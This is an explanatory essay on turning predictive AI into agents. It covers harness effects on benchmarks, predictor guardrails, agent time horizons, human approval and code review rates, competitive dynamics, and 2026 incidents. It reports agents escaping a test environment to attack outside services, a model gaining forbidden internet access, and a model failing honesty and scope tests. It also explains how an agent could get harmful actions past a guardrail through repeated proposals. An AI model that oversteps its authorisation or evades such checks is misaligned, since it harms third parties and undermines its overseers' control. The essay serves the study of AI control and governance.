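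OpenAI had found the same effect in an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and replacing old messages with a summary raised the score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 percent and cut the model's output to about a sixth.

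Much of the gain from Sol to Astra comes from the newer model, so these results don't show that code alone makes an agent. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* rightly warns against comparing Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent, because the lower figure came from the Standard harness. But the headline overstates the harness's role. With settings similar to Astra's, Sol reached only 38.3 percent, though on a different set of games.

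OpenAI also trains its models with retained reasoning and summaries, so the better harness restored the conditions the models had learned in. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes Astra as trained with reinforcement learning as well as pre-training, so it is not a bare predictor. A predictor not trained to use such a harness might gain much less from it.

The comparison is a reason to doubt a laboratory's finding that a model is too weak an agent to be dangerous. The laboratory has tested the model inside one scaffold, and a customer may write a better one. The model can also write part of the scaffold itself. When ARC Prize let Astra run its own code in another setup, Astra built a maze solver, a program that predicted the movements of patrols, and another that checked its predictions against the game.

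### What carries over

Some properties of a predictor survive in the model but not in the system around it.

| Property of the predictor | After adding a scaffold | After training on the results of its actions |
|---|---|---|
| Its probabilities are honest | Yes, though the search favours options it overrates | The reward does not preserve this |
| It keeps no memory between queries | True of the model, false of the system | The model may learn to depend on a stored history |
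| It has no goal | True of the model, false of the system | Probably false of both |
| Its training ignored the effects of its answers | Yes, unless developers use those effects to choose later versions | No |
| People can read the goal | Yes, in the scaffold's instructions | Only in part |

If a predictor's probabilities contain errors, a scaffold that picks the option with the highest estimate will tend to pick one that is too optimistic, and the gap can be large. Suppose ten options each have a true success rate of 50 percent, and the predictor's estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The highest of the ten estimates will be about 65 percent on average. A perfect Bayesian reasoner would correct for this, but a network that only approximates one may not. The problem gets worse as the scaffold considers more options.

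The commenter who called the conversion of oracles into agents inevitable is still fairly optimistic about the result. The commenter thinks that building an agent around a predictor removes a huge obstacle and makes language-model agents easier to align than any other realistic kind of first AGI. People can state the agent's goal in ordinary language and inspect its intermediate steps. A language model imitates the preferences of whatever character it is writing, but these preferences should have much less influence than its general predictions, as long as the prompts don't keep it playing one character throughout a task.

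That condition is becoming harder to meet, because Sol and Astra did better with settings that carry one line of reasoning through a whole game. Some of that reasoning is also hidden from outside testers, which makes the steps harder to inspect. Bengio and colleagues are more pessimistic about building an agent around a language model, because in a context that no developer foresaw, the model could imitate a person who deceives others or protects himself. The optimistic view is therefore more convincing for a disinterested predictor than for the language models that companies now put inside their agents.

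### A predictor that checks an agent

Bengio's group would also use the Predictor as a guardrail for an agent. Before the agent acts, the Predictor estimates the chance that the action would break at least one of several plausible readings of the safety rules. In the version *AI Safety* describes, the surrounding code then lets the action proceed, asks for further checks or human approval, or blocks it and switches to a safer fallback.

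Blocking an answer is simpler than blocking an action. If an agent is halfway through moving customer records between two databases, stopping it may leave some records in neither. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* accepts that an agent needs a cautious default action for such cases but does not specify one.

An agent can also test a guardrail far more often than an ordinary user does. If the guardrail misses one harmful proposal in 1,000, and the misses are independent, an agent that makes 1,000 different harmful proposals has a 63 percent chance of getting at least one through. This can happen without the agent intending harm, if it keeps looking for a plan that achieves its goal and passes the check. Limiting the number of rejected proposals would help, but some harmless jobs would be abandoned too.

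The limit on dangerous Predictors in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) covers only a single Predictor, not agents built on top of it or several Predictors interacting. The paper leaves safety cases for both to future work. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues had suggested that stronger assurances would require limits on how developers build the agent, and that a good starting point might be a Scientist AI turned into an agent with its guardrails in place. The group treats turning a predictor into an agent as something to do carefully, as well as a misuse to prevent.

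*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves under standard cryptographic assumptions that no efficient external filter can catch all the harmful behaviour of every possible model, so a guardrail cannot by itself guarantee that an arbitrary agent is safe. Ball, Gluch and colleagues also ask why anyone would run an untrusted agent if the guardrail has to be just as intelligent. One possible reason is that using the agent takes fewer queries. In the five-step job, an agent that proposes one action per step needs five queries, and two harm estimates for each action bring the total to 15. Choosing the actions with the Predictor alone takes 50 queries before any check for harm.

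### The planning overhang

One writer who worries about AI agents has suggested that better tools could make the eventual danger worse. If excellent forecasting and planning tools already exist, an agent with a harmful goal can use them from its first day. That would remove the early period people might have hoped for, when agents were poor planners with little influence on the world. The writer tentatively calls this situation a "planning overhang", by analogy with a hardware overhang, in which spare computing power is already available to the first program able to exploit it.

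The argument also implies that improving a planning tool from below human level to human level helps people little, because they can already plan that well, but gives a weak agent an ability it lacked. The writer raises the possible conclusion that developers should speed up work on agents and slow down work on planning tools, so that powerful agents arrive while the tools are still poor.

Bengio and colleagues' plans for Scientist AI suggest an argument against slowing down tool AIs. People could use a predictor they trust to investigate whether and how anyone can build a safe superintelligent agent. If they had to rely on an untrusted agent instead, it might propose code with a back door that they couldn't detect. Slowing down the tools would therefore take this help away from the people trying to make agents safe.

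An overhang also needs time to build up. General language models have had little, since people tried to make GPT-3 into an agent within weeks of getting access. Sol's low score shows that some ability can still go unused until somebody changes the settings, and a specialised system such as AlphaFold could serve other people's agents for years without becoming one. The worry is therefore most reasonable for a powerful predictor that its developers keep away from agents for a long time and then lose control of, for instance if the weights are stolen. This risk justifies guarding the weights closely, but it is a poor reason to hurry the development of agents that nobody yet knows how to make safe.

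## What developers and users have chosen since 2022

In 2023, eleven years after Karnofsky's critique, people on an online forum discussed which side had made the better forecast. One commenter thought both sides had been fairly wrong. AI had become much more general than the defenders of tools expected, with a single system useful for many things. But it was also hardly agentic, and the commenter had expected such generality to require agency. After rereading Karnofsky, the commenter judged him less harshly, because his main argument, that a general AI need not be an agent, fitted the AI of 2023 well.

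Others thought it was too early to judge. One person wrote that year that developers were turning language models into agents as fast as they could, as Branwen had predicted. Another promised to admit to having been very wrong if, in 2028, the most general systems were still basically autocomplete, could not take long series of actions on their own or learn as they went, and nobody had coordinated to slow work on agents. Companies paused some work in 2026 after agents exceeded their instructions, but agents were already taking long series of actions by then.

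### How long a job an agent can finish

METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, publishes the best-known measure of this ability. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time a skilled human needs for tasks that the model would have a 50% chance of completing. METR uses more than a hundred tasks, mainly involving software, and times experts on most of them. It then runs each model six times on every task, inside a scaffold, and fits a curve that predicts success from the human time.

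| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The first two values come from January 2026, when METR (2026) recalculated its estimates with a larger set of tasks. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 percent. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so the last row shows only that Mythos has reached the top of the scale.

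The horizon grew at least 270-fold in three years, doubling every four and a half months or faster. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, had found a doubling about every seven months since 2019.

Succeeding half the time is a low standard for work that nobody supervises, and METR also publishes 80% horizons, which are shorter. To see how much the standard matters, suppose the odds of success halve whenever a task becomes twice as long. A model with a 50% horizon of h then completes a task of length t with probability

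P = h / (h + t)

On an illustrative curve, a model that succeeds half the time on 16-hour tasks would succeed 80 percent of the time on 4-hour tasks, but would reach 99 percent only on tasks of less than ten minutes. Real curves are steeper for some models than for others. METR doesn't report the task lengths at which models reach 99 percent, because measuring them would take many more tasks, but it expects them to follow a similar trend.

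METR's tasks are also cleaner than most real work, with clear instructions and a program that scores the result. METR found that agents did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole. The human completion times come from people new to the project, who probably need longer than its regular staff.

In September 2026, OpenAI said that more than half of its agents' successful tasks lasting four to eight hours had still needed human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. This figure excludes failed tasks, so the agents completed fewer than half of all such tasks on their own.

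The early horizons help explain what surprised the commenter in 2023. Letting a model act alone had little benefit if it failed half the jobs that took a person three and a half minutes. The 2025 paper attributes most of the later growth in horizons to models becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes, which matter far more in long jobs than in single answers. A model could therefore become very general by learning to predict text, years before it was reliable enough to act.

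### What companies sell and who uses it

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 prominent agents available at the end of 2025. Developers had released 24 of them, or given them major agentic features, in the previous two years. Some had started as tools. ChatGPT and the search service Perplexity both appeared in 2022, and their developers later added the ability to act.

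The index describes autonomy by the user's role, from level 1, where the user directs the work and makes the decisions, to level 5, where the user only observes.

| Type of product | Number | Typical autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Chat with agentic tools | 12 | Levels 1 to 3 |
| Browser agents | 5 | Levels 4 to 5 |
| Business agents, while the customer designs them | 13 | Levels 1 to 2 |
| The same business agents, once they are running | 13 | Levels 3 to 5 |

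Many business agents start work when an email arrives or a database changes, without anyone asking them to. Some browser agents stop for approval only at risky steps such as logging in or paying. A single chat product can both answer questions and act on websites, and Staufer and colleagues warn that users may not anticipate which requests will have consequences outside the chat. Users who don't anticipate this haven't really chosen an agent over a tool.

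Almost all the products use models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, which also answer questions in ordinary chat, so the scaffold is again most of what makes these products agents. The index can't show what share of AI products are agents, because a product had to be fairly autonomous to be included. Staufer and colleagues worked from public information and letters to developers, and did not test the agents.

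The best recent figures on adoption come from the consulting firm McKinsey's survey of 1,719 people in May and June 2026. Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) report in *The state of AI in 2026* that 40 percent of respondents from companies with revenues of at least $1 billion said their company was scaling agents in some part of its business, up from 27 percent a year earlier. Among smaller organisations the share stayed at 22 percent.

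Chatbots remain more common than agents, with 47 percent of all respondents saying their organisations were scaling chatbots across the enterprise, compared with about 20 percent for agents. Only 37 percent attributed any effect on earnings to AI, the same as the year before. Large companies are adopting agents, but the survey provides no evidence yet that companies without them are losing money as a result.

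Agents have spread furthest in programming, though estimates of how much code AI writes vary widely. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to recognise AI-written functions in the work of 160,097 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They estimate that AI writes 29 percent of Python functions in the United States. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic claims that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025.

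Anthropic reported that figure about its own product, and its staff are not typical users. Neither number separates agents from tools, because a function counts as AI-written whether an agent wrote it or a programmer accepted it from autocomplete.

### Who approves the steps

Until August 2026, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20 percent of sessions. Among people with about 750 sessions, the share was more than 40 percent.

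The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. A turn is the stretch of work between one message from the user and the next. Anthropic concludes that people stop approving each step and start watching for problems instead. That is reasonable, but not every interruption is a safety check. Users interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction in 32 percent of cases, and because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17 percent. The figures also compare accounts of different ages, so some of the difference may reflect which users stayed.

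Anthropic also examined nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. About 73 percent appeared to have a human involved in some way, which is a much looser standard than approval of every step. The share was 87 percent for the simplest tasks and 67 percent for complex ones. Anthropic used Claude to make these judgments from single actions, with no data on how customers used the results, so the figures may leave out some human checks.

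People may approve an agent's actions without reviewing them carefully. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 percent of requests for permission to take an action but reject 39 percent of plans. But most individual actions are probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading the requests.

A controlled experiment gives better evidence. Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replace one permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more requests. An automatic checker blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

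The testers worked in an artificial environment and had nothing of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than real users. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to show that its checker beats manual approval. Still, the 40-step example assumed 90 percent for its reviewer, and 13.6 percent is so far below this that step-by-step approval would look weak even after a large correction.

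On August 14, 2026, Anthropic made the automatic checker the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. The checker is meant to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. When it blocks one, Claude usually looks for a safer method or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. On October 22, it said that most Claude apps on these plans would get the same default the following week.

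Claude Code used to work as a tool by default, but it now works as an agent for most new users. Many users had already made that change themselves. According to Anthropic, 25 percent of interactive sessions started with all permission checks bypassed. The new default may therefore mean more supervision for those users and less for those who had been reading each request.

People still make most of the larger decisions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that users made about 70 percent of the decisions about what to do and 20 percent of the decisions about how to do it. Each prompt set off about five actions in a typical novice session and 12 in an expert one, so people who understood the task better handed over more work with each prompt.

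This division of labour resembles Drexler's distinction between guiding a process and taking part in it. It also fits Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that human work would shift towards specifying tasks and supervising them. But the study covers only interactive sessions, where a person is always present. It leaves out automated runs, in which people probably make fewer of the decisions. Anthropic says these runs are a substantial share of activity.

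### How the 2012 forecasts have done

Some of Karnofsky's claims have held up better than others. He was right that a very general system need not be an agent, and that a tool mode would remain available. People can still use the leading models just to answer questions, and chatbots are still the most widely scaled kind of AI in McKinsey's survey.

He was badly wrong that connecting a tool to the world would be neither easy nor tempting. People were tempted even when the results were poor, and it became easy enough for companies to sell it as a product to customers who can't program. He also expected tools to be the default, but a leading coding product now uses an agent by default. His expectation holds up better outside coding. Anthropic reports that software engineering accounts for nearly half of the agent actions on its API, and that no other field accounts for more than a few percent.

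Tallinn was more accurate about what people would do. The program that turns a model into an agent turned out to be trivial, and many users wanted to spend less time approving the agent's steps. But he feared the conversion of an oracle far more capable than people, and these products don't show whether that would be as disastrous as he thought.

The record gives less support to Yudkowsky's argument that a powerful oracle needs goals even to decide how to think. Models acquired a great deal of general ability by predicting text, without anyone giving them a goal to pursue in the world. A defender could reply that those models were not powerful in the sense he meant, and that developers have since relied heavily on reinforcement learning. The record therefore refutes the claim for systems like GPT-4 but leaves it open for superhuman ones.

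Branwen, writing after Karnofsky and Tallinn, was right that AI would move from tools toward agents. He did not account well for the intervening years, when people mostly used the world's most general AI by chatting with it. Data on programmers can also provide a test of his economic argument, that companies remove the human once the human becomes the slowest step.

### Where the gains stop

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub as they adopted three generations of AI. The first is autocomplete, a tool that suggests code while a person types. The second is agents that write and edit code alongside the developer, and the third is agents that take an assignment and work on it alone. The researchers matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier, when fewer people were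 using AI.

Commits (saved bundles of related changes) rose by about 40 percent with autocomplete, 140 percent once developers added the first kind of agent, and 180 percent with both kinds. The increase was smaller at each later stage of production.

| Output per developer, after adopting all three | Multiple of the earlier level |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Proposed changes for others to review | 2.5 |
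| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Software releases | 1.3 |

Autocomplete alone raised releases by 10 percent. Adding agents to it therefore doubled the number of commits but increased releases by only about 18 percent. This is one of the few direct comparisons between a tool and an agent on real work, but it is imperfect because the underlying models improved between generations. Autocomplete is also a very limited tool, and a good chatbot might have closed some of the gap.

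Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by the work that people still do, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the code that arrives from an earlier stage and the human effort at the next one. An elasticity of zero would mean that more of one could never make up for less of the other. If X is the amount of code, H is the human effort, both start at 1 and both have equal weight (an assumption made here only to keep the arithmetic simple), output is

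Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent −3 comes from (0.25 − 1)/0.25. Doubling the code while human effort stays the same raises output by 21 percent, and adding more code can never raise it by more than 26 percent. As with Amdahl's law, any further gains must come from the human stage.

More releases don't necessarily mean more useful software. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps across four large app marketplaces, but no increase in the total use of new apps during their first three months. The new apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them.

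*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a single software company, whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double their productivity within a year. The measure was the number of pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before anyone merges them. By April 2026, the average developer was producing 2.09 times as many as before the announcement.

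Some of that increase might have happened without AI. The researchers compared the change in each developer's output after adopting AI with the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same over those months. Their preferred estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46, but they say the exact effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. The company paid for unlimited use, so its gains are probably larger than most companies would see.

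Human review did not keep up with the growth in pull requests. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that received human review fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 percent. The share that received an automated review rose from about 19 to 84 percent.

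The company's total number of pull requests tripled, and the share without a human review rose from 11 to 32 percent. The number with a human review more than doubled, while the number without one grew roughly ninefold. This is close to what Branwen would have predicted, except that the company kept people in the process even as it removed them from a growing share of the checks.

The quality measures available to He and colleagues did not get worse. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes, and fixes were no more likely than new features to follow AI-written changes. These measures would miss many security flaws and problems that make code hard to maintain, so they rule out a sudden collapse in quality but not a slow decline.

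Evidence from public projects is more mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 2,135 code repositories from AI developers and other organisations with AI projects. By the end of the study period, at least 17 percent of pull requests showed traces of AI. Humans usually reviewed these less often than other pull requests, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few very active people caused most of it.

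In early 2024, before AI left any detectable traces in the data, the human review rate was about 80 percent for most work but only about 50 percent for the contributors whom the paper calls fleet operators, who appear to rely most on automation. The fleet operators' rate later fell below 30 percent. For everyone else, human review of work without AI stayed near 80 percent throughout, so agents don't seem to have weakened the general habit of review in these projects so far.

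### Whether users asked for this

The move towards agents might come mainly from users, who want their work done, or from companies, which have promised investors and customers a new kind of product. The difference matters for safety because if users insist on agents, a developer that holds back will lose them to a rival. But if a few developers are mainly responsible for the move, they could reverse much of it by changing their defaults and prices.

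There is plenty of evidence that developers are promoting agents. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, predicted in January 2025 that the first agents might join the workforce that year, and Microsoft built its 2025 developer conference around an "age of AI agents", as If Anyone Builds It recounts. Anthropic has stopped charging its individual and team customers for the extra computation its automatic checker uses, which makes the autonomous setting cheaper. Employers are also pushing their staff to use AI. Shopify made effective use of AI a basic expectation of every employee, and Coinbase dismissed engineers who did not adopt the tools, according to He and colleagues.

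Users have shown demand as well. METR (2026) tried to repeat an experiment in which programmers do some tasks with AI and some without, but many more programmers now declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. METR thinks this makes its estimate of the speed-up too low, since those who refuse are probably the ones who gain most. It had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which must have put some people off. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that generative AI was worth $172 billion a year to American consumers by early 2026, 54 percent more than a year before.

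Both findings concern AI in general, and a programmer who refuses to work without AI might be content with a chatbot. The best evidence of demand for agents in particular is that many Claude Code users, especially experienced ones, turned off step-by-step approval while it was still the default. Even so, most sessions by experienced users did not run with full automatic approval, and some users may only have wanted to avoid a badly designed stream of approval requests.

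At the company that He and colleagues studied, it is hard to separate developers' own choice to use AI from their employer's pressure to use it. Output changed little when the officer announced the target, but rose when each developer started using AI, which suggests that developers found it useful. However, many of them started because of the announcement. Average spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer a month, but the developers weren't paying, so the increase is weaker evidence of demand than if they had spent their own money.

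Anthropic's announcement of its new default doesn't include the share of new users who switch back to manual approval, which would show how many people object to the change. A better test would assign new users one default or the other at random. If most people kept the setting they were given, the developer's choice would explain more of the trend than users' preferences do.

Researchers could measure demand for agency itself by adapting METR's experiment. They could ask programmers how much they would accept to give up agents for a month while keeping a chatbot built on the same model, then pay some of them to do it. A high price would mean that users value having the AI act for them, apart from the quality of its answers. Companies could run a similar test by charging departments the full cost of their agents, ending any requirement to use them, and checking a few months later which departments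 had gone back to chat.

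## Whether accidents, law or agreements can keep systems as tools

A developer that wanted its systems to stay tools could change its own defaults right away, but not its rivals'. A simple game shows why that matters. Two firms each choose whether to sell tools or agents. The figures are invented and show each firm's profit after it pays for the accidents its products cause.

| | Firm B sells tools | Firm B sells agents |
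|---|---|---|
| Firm A sells tools | A earns 10, B earns 10 | A earns 4, B earns 14 |
| Firm A sells agents | A earns 14, B earns 4 | A earns 8, B earns 8 |

If B sells tools, A earns 14 from agents and only 10 from tools. If B sells agents, A earns 8 from agents and 4 from tools. So A prefers agents whatever B does, and B is in the same position. Each ends up with 8, although each would have earned 10 if both had sold tools. Exchanging promises doesn't help, because a firm that trusts its rival's promise still gains 4 by breaking its own.

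If a government charges a penalty f to any firm that sells agents, agents earn 14 − f against a rival with tools and 8 − f against a rival with agents. Tools are the better choice in both cases once f is above 4. A smaller penalty only reduces the firms' earnings. With a penalty of 3, for example, both still sell agents and earn 5 each. A regulator that catches one offender in five would need a fine above 20 to make the average penalty exceed 4.

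A reward of more than 4 for selling tools would work equally well. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*), hopes for something similar from what he calls a race to the top. He writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice attracted them, and that those companies then become much more interested in that practice. He also calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real", and gives no figures for the strength of either race.

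### What the game leaves out

Real firms compete for years, which can make restraint last. Suppose each firm sells tools until the other switches to agents, then sells agents forever, and each values next year's profit at d times this year's. Keeping to tools earns 10 every year. Switching earns 14 once and 8 a year afterwards. Restraint pays if

10 ≥ 14(1 − d) + 8d

which holds when d is at least 2/3. But each firm has to notice when the other switches. If the switch stays hidden for two years, d² must be at least 2/3, so d must be about 0.82. Inspections can therefore help even without fines. OpenAI says it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

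The game also ignores everyone except the two firms. Suppose accidents cost each firm 3 when both sell agents. If strangers bore that cost instead, each firm would earn 11, which is more than the 10 from tools, and neither would have a reason to ask for a rule. Customers might also prefer that both firms sell agents. The game leaves out foreign competitors and products between a tool and an agent, and nobody has measured whether real profits follow this pattern. The events of 2026 provide a rough test.

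### The accidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a controlled test environment and into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). In June, OpenAI agents had reached an Australian government portal. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

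The July agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. The damage was small, but *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that more capable agents with the same faults could have caused a catastrophe. It adds that similar, less severe incidents had happened at other companies, including Amodei's own.

OpenAI first responded to the July incident by restricting agency. It immediately stopped running its frontier models in research clusters on jobs that could execute code, and it later paused some training for two weeks. On September 20, a model in training gained internet access it was not supposed to have, and OpenAI paused again. This time it stopped training, evaluation and "inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, in the company's words, quoted by the Press Trust of India in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses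 internet curbs* (2026). During this pause, those models could still answer questions inside the company but could not act, which is roughly what Karnofsky meant by a tool mode.

OpenAI also called off the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty, according to *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026). OpenAI said the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization". This fault matters far more in an agent than in a system that only answers questions.

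Amodei's September essay called on the industry to slow down enough for companies to make their models safe and for outsiders to check them. He wrote that this did not mean halting training. A slowdown made little sense to him in 2023, because models then could not act as coherent agents and people could learn little about the dangers by studying them. Researchers can learn a great deal from today's models. This is a reason to study agents for longer before building stronger ones, but not a reason to replace them with tools.

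### What had resumed by December

OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days. The company resumed training its most capable models and using them internally on October 1, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI now cuts these models off from the internet during training and says it will keep doing so until it has adequate safeguards, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*.

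OpenAI continued to sell agents despite the pause. On September 29, two days before the pause ended, it launched GPT-6.1 Sol, which it advertised for coding and computer use. It followed with GPT-6.1 Terra on October 26, promising computer use "at scale".

OpenAI began selling the successor to its shelved Astra model on November 17, less than two months after the cancellation, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first public OpenAI model that the company rates "High" for its ability to speed up AI development. OpenAI expanded its monitoring and tightened its filters for dangerous requests at the same time.

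Anthropic later delayed its own training, saying on November 30 that it had moved the first and most expensive stage for its next model from November to January at the earliest. It also said it would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model to improve the capabilities of later ones. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that no security incident prompted the delay. Smaller-scale research continues, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

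| Step | What it limited | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's September pause | Training and tool use of its most capable models | Ended October 1 |
| OpenAI's internet block | What its most capable models can reach during training | No announced end |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | One release | Successor on sale |
| Anthropic's training delay | The start of one model's training | January at the earliest |
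| Anthropic's 14-day wait | One use of each new frontier model | Announced as an experiment |

Most of these steps changed when an agent would arrive, and few changed what it could do. The clearest exception is the internet block, which cuts off a model's internet access while it is in force. But the block applies only during training, so customers' agents can still go online. The 14-day wait also restricts what a model can do, but only for one kind of work and for two weeks.

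Companies meanwhile kept giving their systems more autonomy. In October, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had designed improved quantum circuits by proposing a design, receiving a score from an automatic evaluator and trying again. No person took part between rounds, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control*.

These events only partly fit the game. If the firms cared only about the current year's profit, neither would hold back alone, yet both did, and both acknowledged that this put them at a competitive disadvantage. However, they gave up days or weeks of development and kept selling agents throughout. OpenAI's restraint also followed accidents, which gave the company its own reasons to be careful.

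The size of the cost is unclear. Anthropic's shares rose 16 percent on the day it announced its delay, according to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, but that same day a broker recommended the shares and a major index added them. The talk of slowing down did worry some startup customers, according to the headline of Hornstein's *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers*.

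### Promises without penalties

Anthropic once made a stronger commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing dangerous capabilities. It pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but the version that took effect in February 2026 dropped that pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This follows the reasoning of the two-firm game, in which a firm loses little by holding back if it is well ahead but a lot if it is not. The company can still choose to wait, as the November delay shows, but it presents its recent measures as experiments and can end them.

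The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Donald Trump and six technology companies signed on September 29, has a similar weakness. The Associated Press reports in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) that the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These measures don't require companies to sell tools rather than agents, and a company that ignores them faces no legal penalty. Auditors could still help rivals trust one another, since restraint in the repeated game depends on detecting when a rival switches to agents.

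Such trust requires auditors with enough access. Anthropic and OpenAI both promised outside evaluators the access an employee would have. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi welcomes that promise but writes that the companies have not fully kept it, partly to protect their intellectual property.

Companies also can't simply agree to hold back, because competition authorities might treat a joint slowdown as a cartel. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such a slowdown would be legal, UA.News reports. Amodei wants legislation to make compliance compulsory, as it is for aircraft and medicines. He argues that self-regulation isn't enough because a single company that refuses to comply could endanger the public, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. OpenAI also says shared standards are needed so that caution does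 not become a competitive disadvantage, according to Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*.

Neither company is asking for a law to keep AI a tool. Amodei proposes audits, a power to block dangerous models, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model can work on its successors. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They would measure progress partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text.

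Perplexity is an awkward basis for a limit because it doesn't measure whether a model can act. Such a limit could stop an excellent predictor with no goals while allowing a weaker model to run unsupervised. OpenAI would also use other evaluations, and its first test for going further would be whether people can monitor the model. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, which makes their results hard to compare.

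### Aguirre's proposal to build tools instead

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, makes a fuller case for tools in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He reads the "A" in AGI as "autonomous" and thinks the most dangerous systems are those that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Existing systems that lack generality include AlphaFold, which is highly intelligent, and self-driving cars, which are autonomous. Aguirre would let companies build powerful systems that lack at least one of the three properties, but not systems with all three.

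His proposal begins with tracking the large amounts of computation that advanced AI requires. Governments would then cap computation at 10^27 arithmetic operations for training a model and 10^20 operations per second for running one. Developers of systems with all three properties would also face strict liability, meaning they would have to pay for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Less dangerous systems would face lighter rules.

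In the two-firm game, liability raises the penalty for selling agents. A cap on computation is instead meant to make the most dangerous products impossible to build, which is useful against a firm that would willingly pay a fine. But the cap does not distinguish tools from agents. It would apply to an enormous Scientist AI as well as to an enormous agent, and a better scaffold could turn a model under the cap into a capable agent. The cap would also have to fall as developers learned to do more with less computation.

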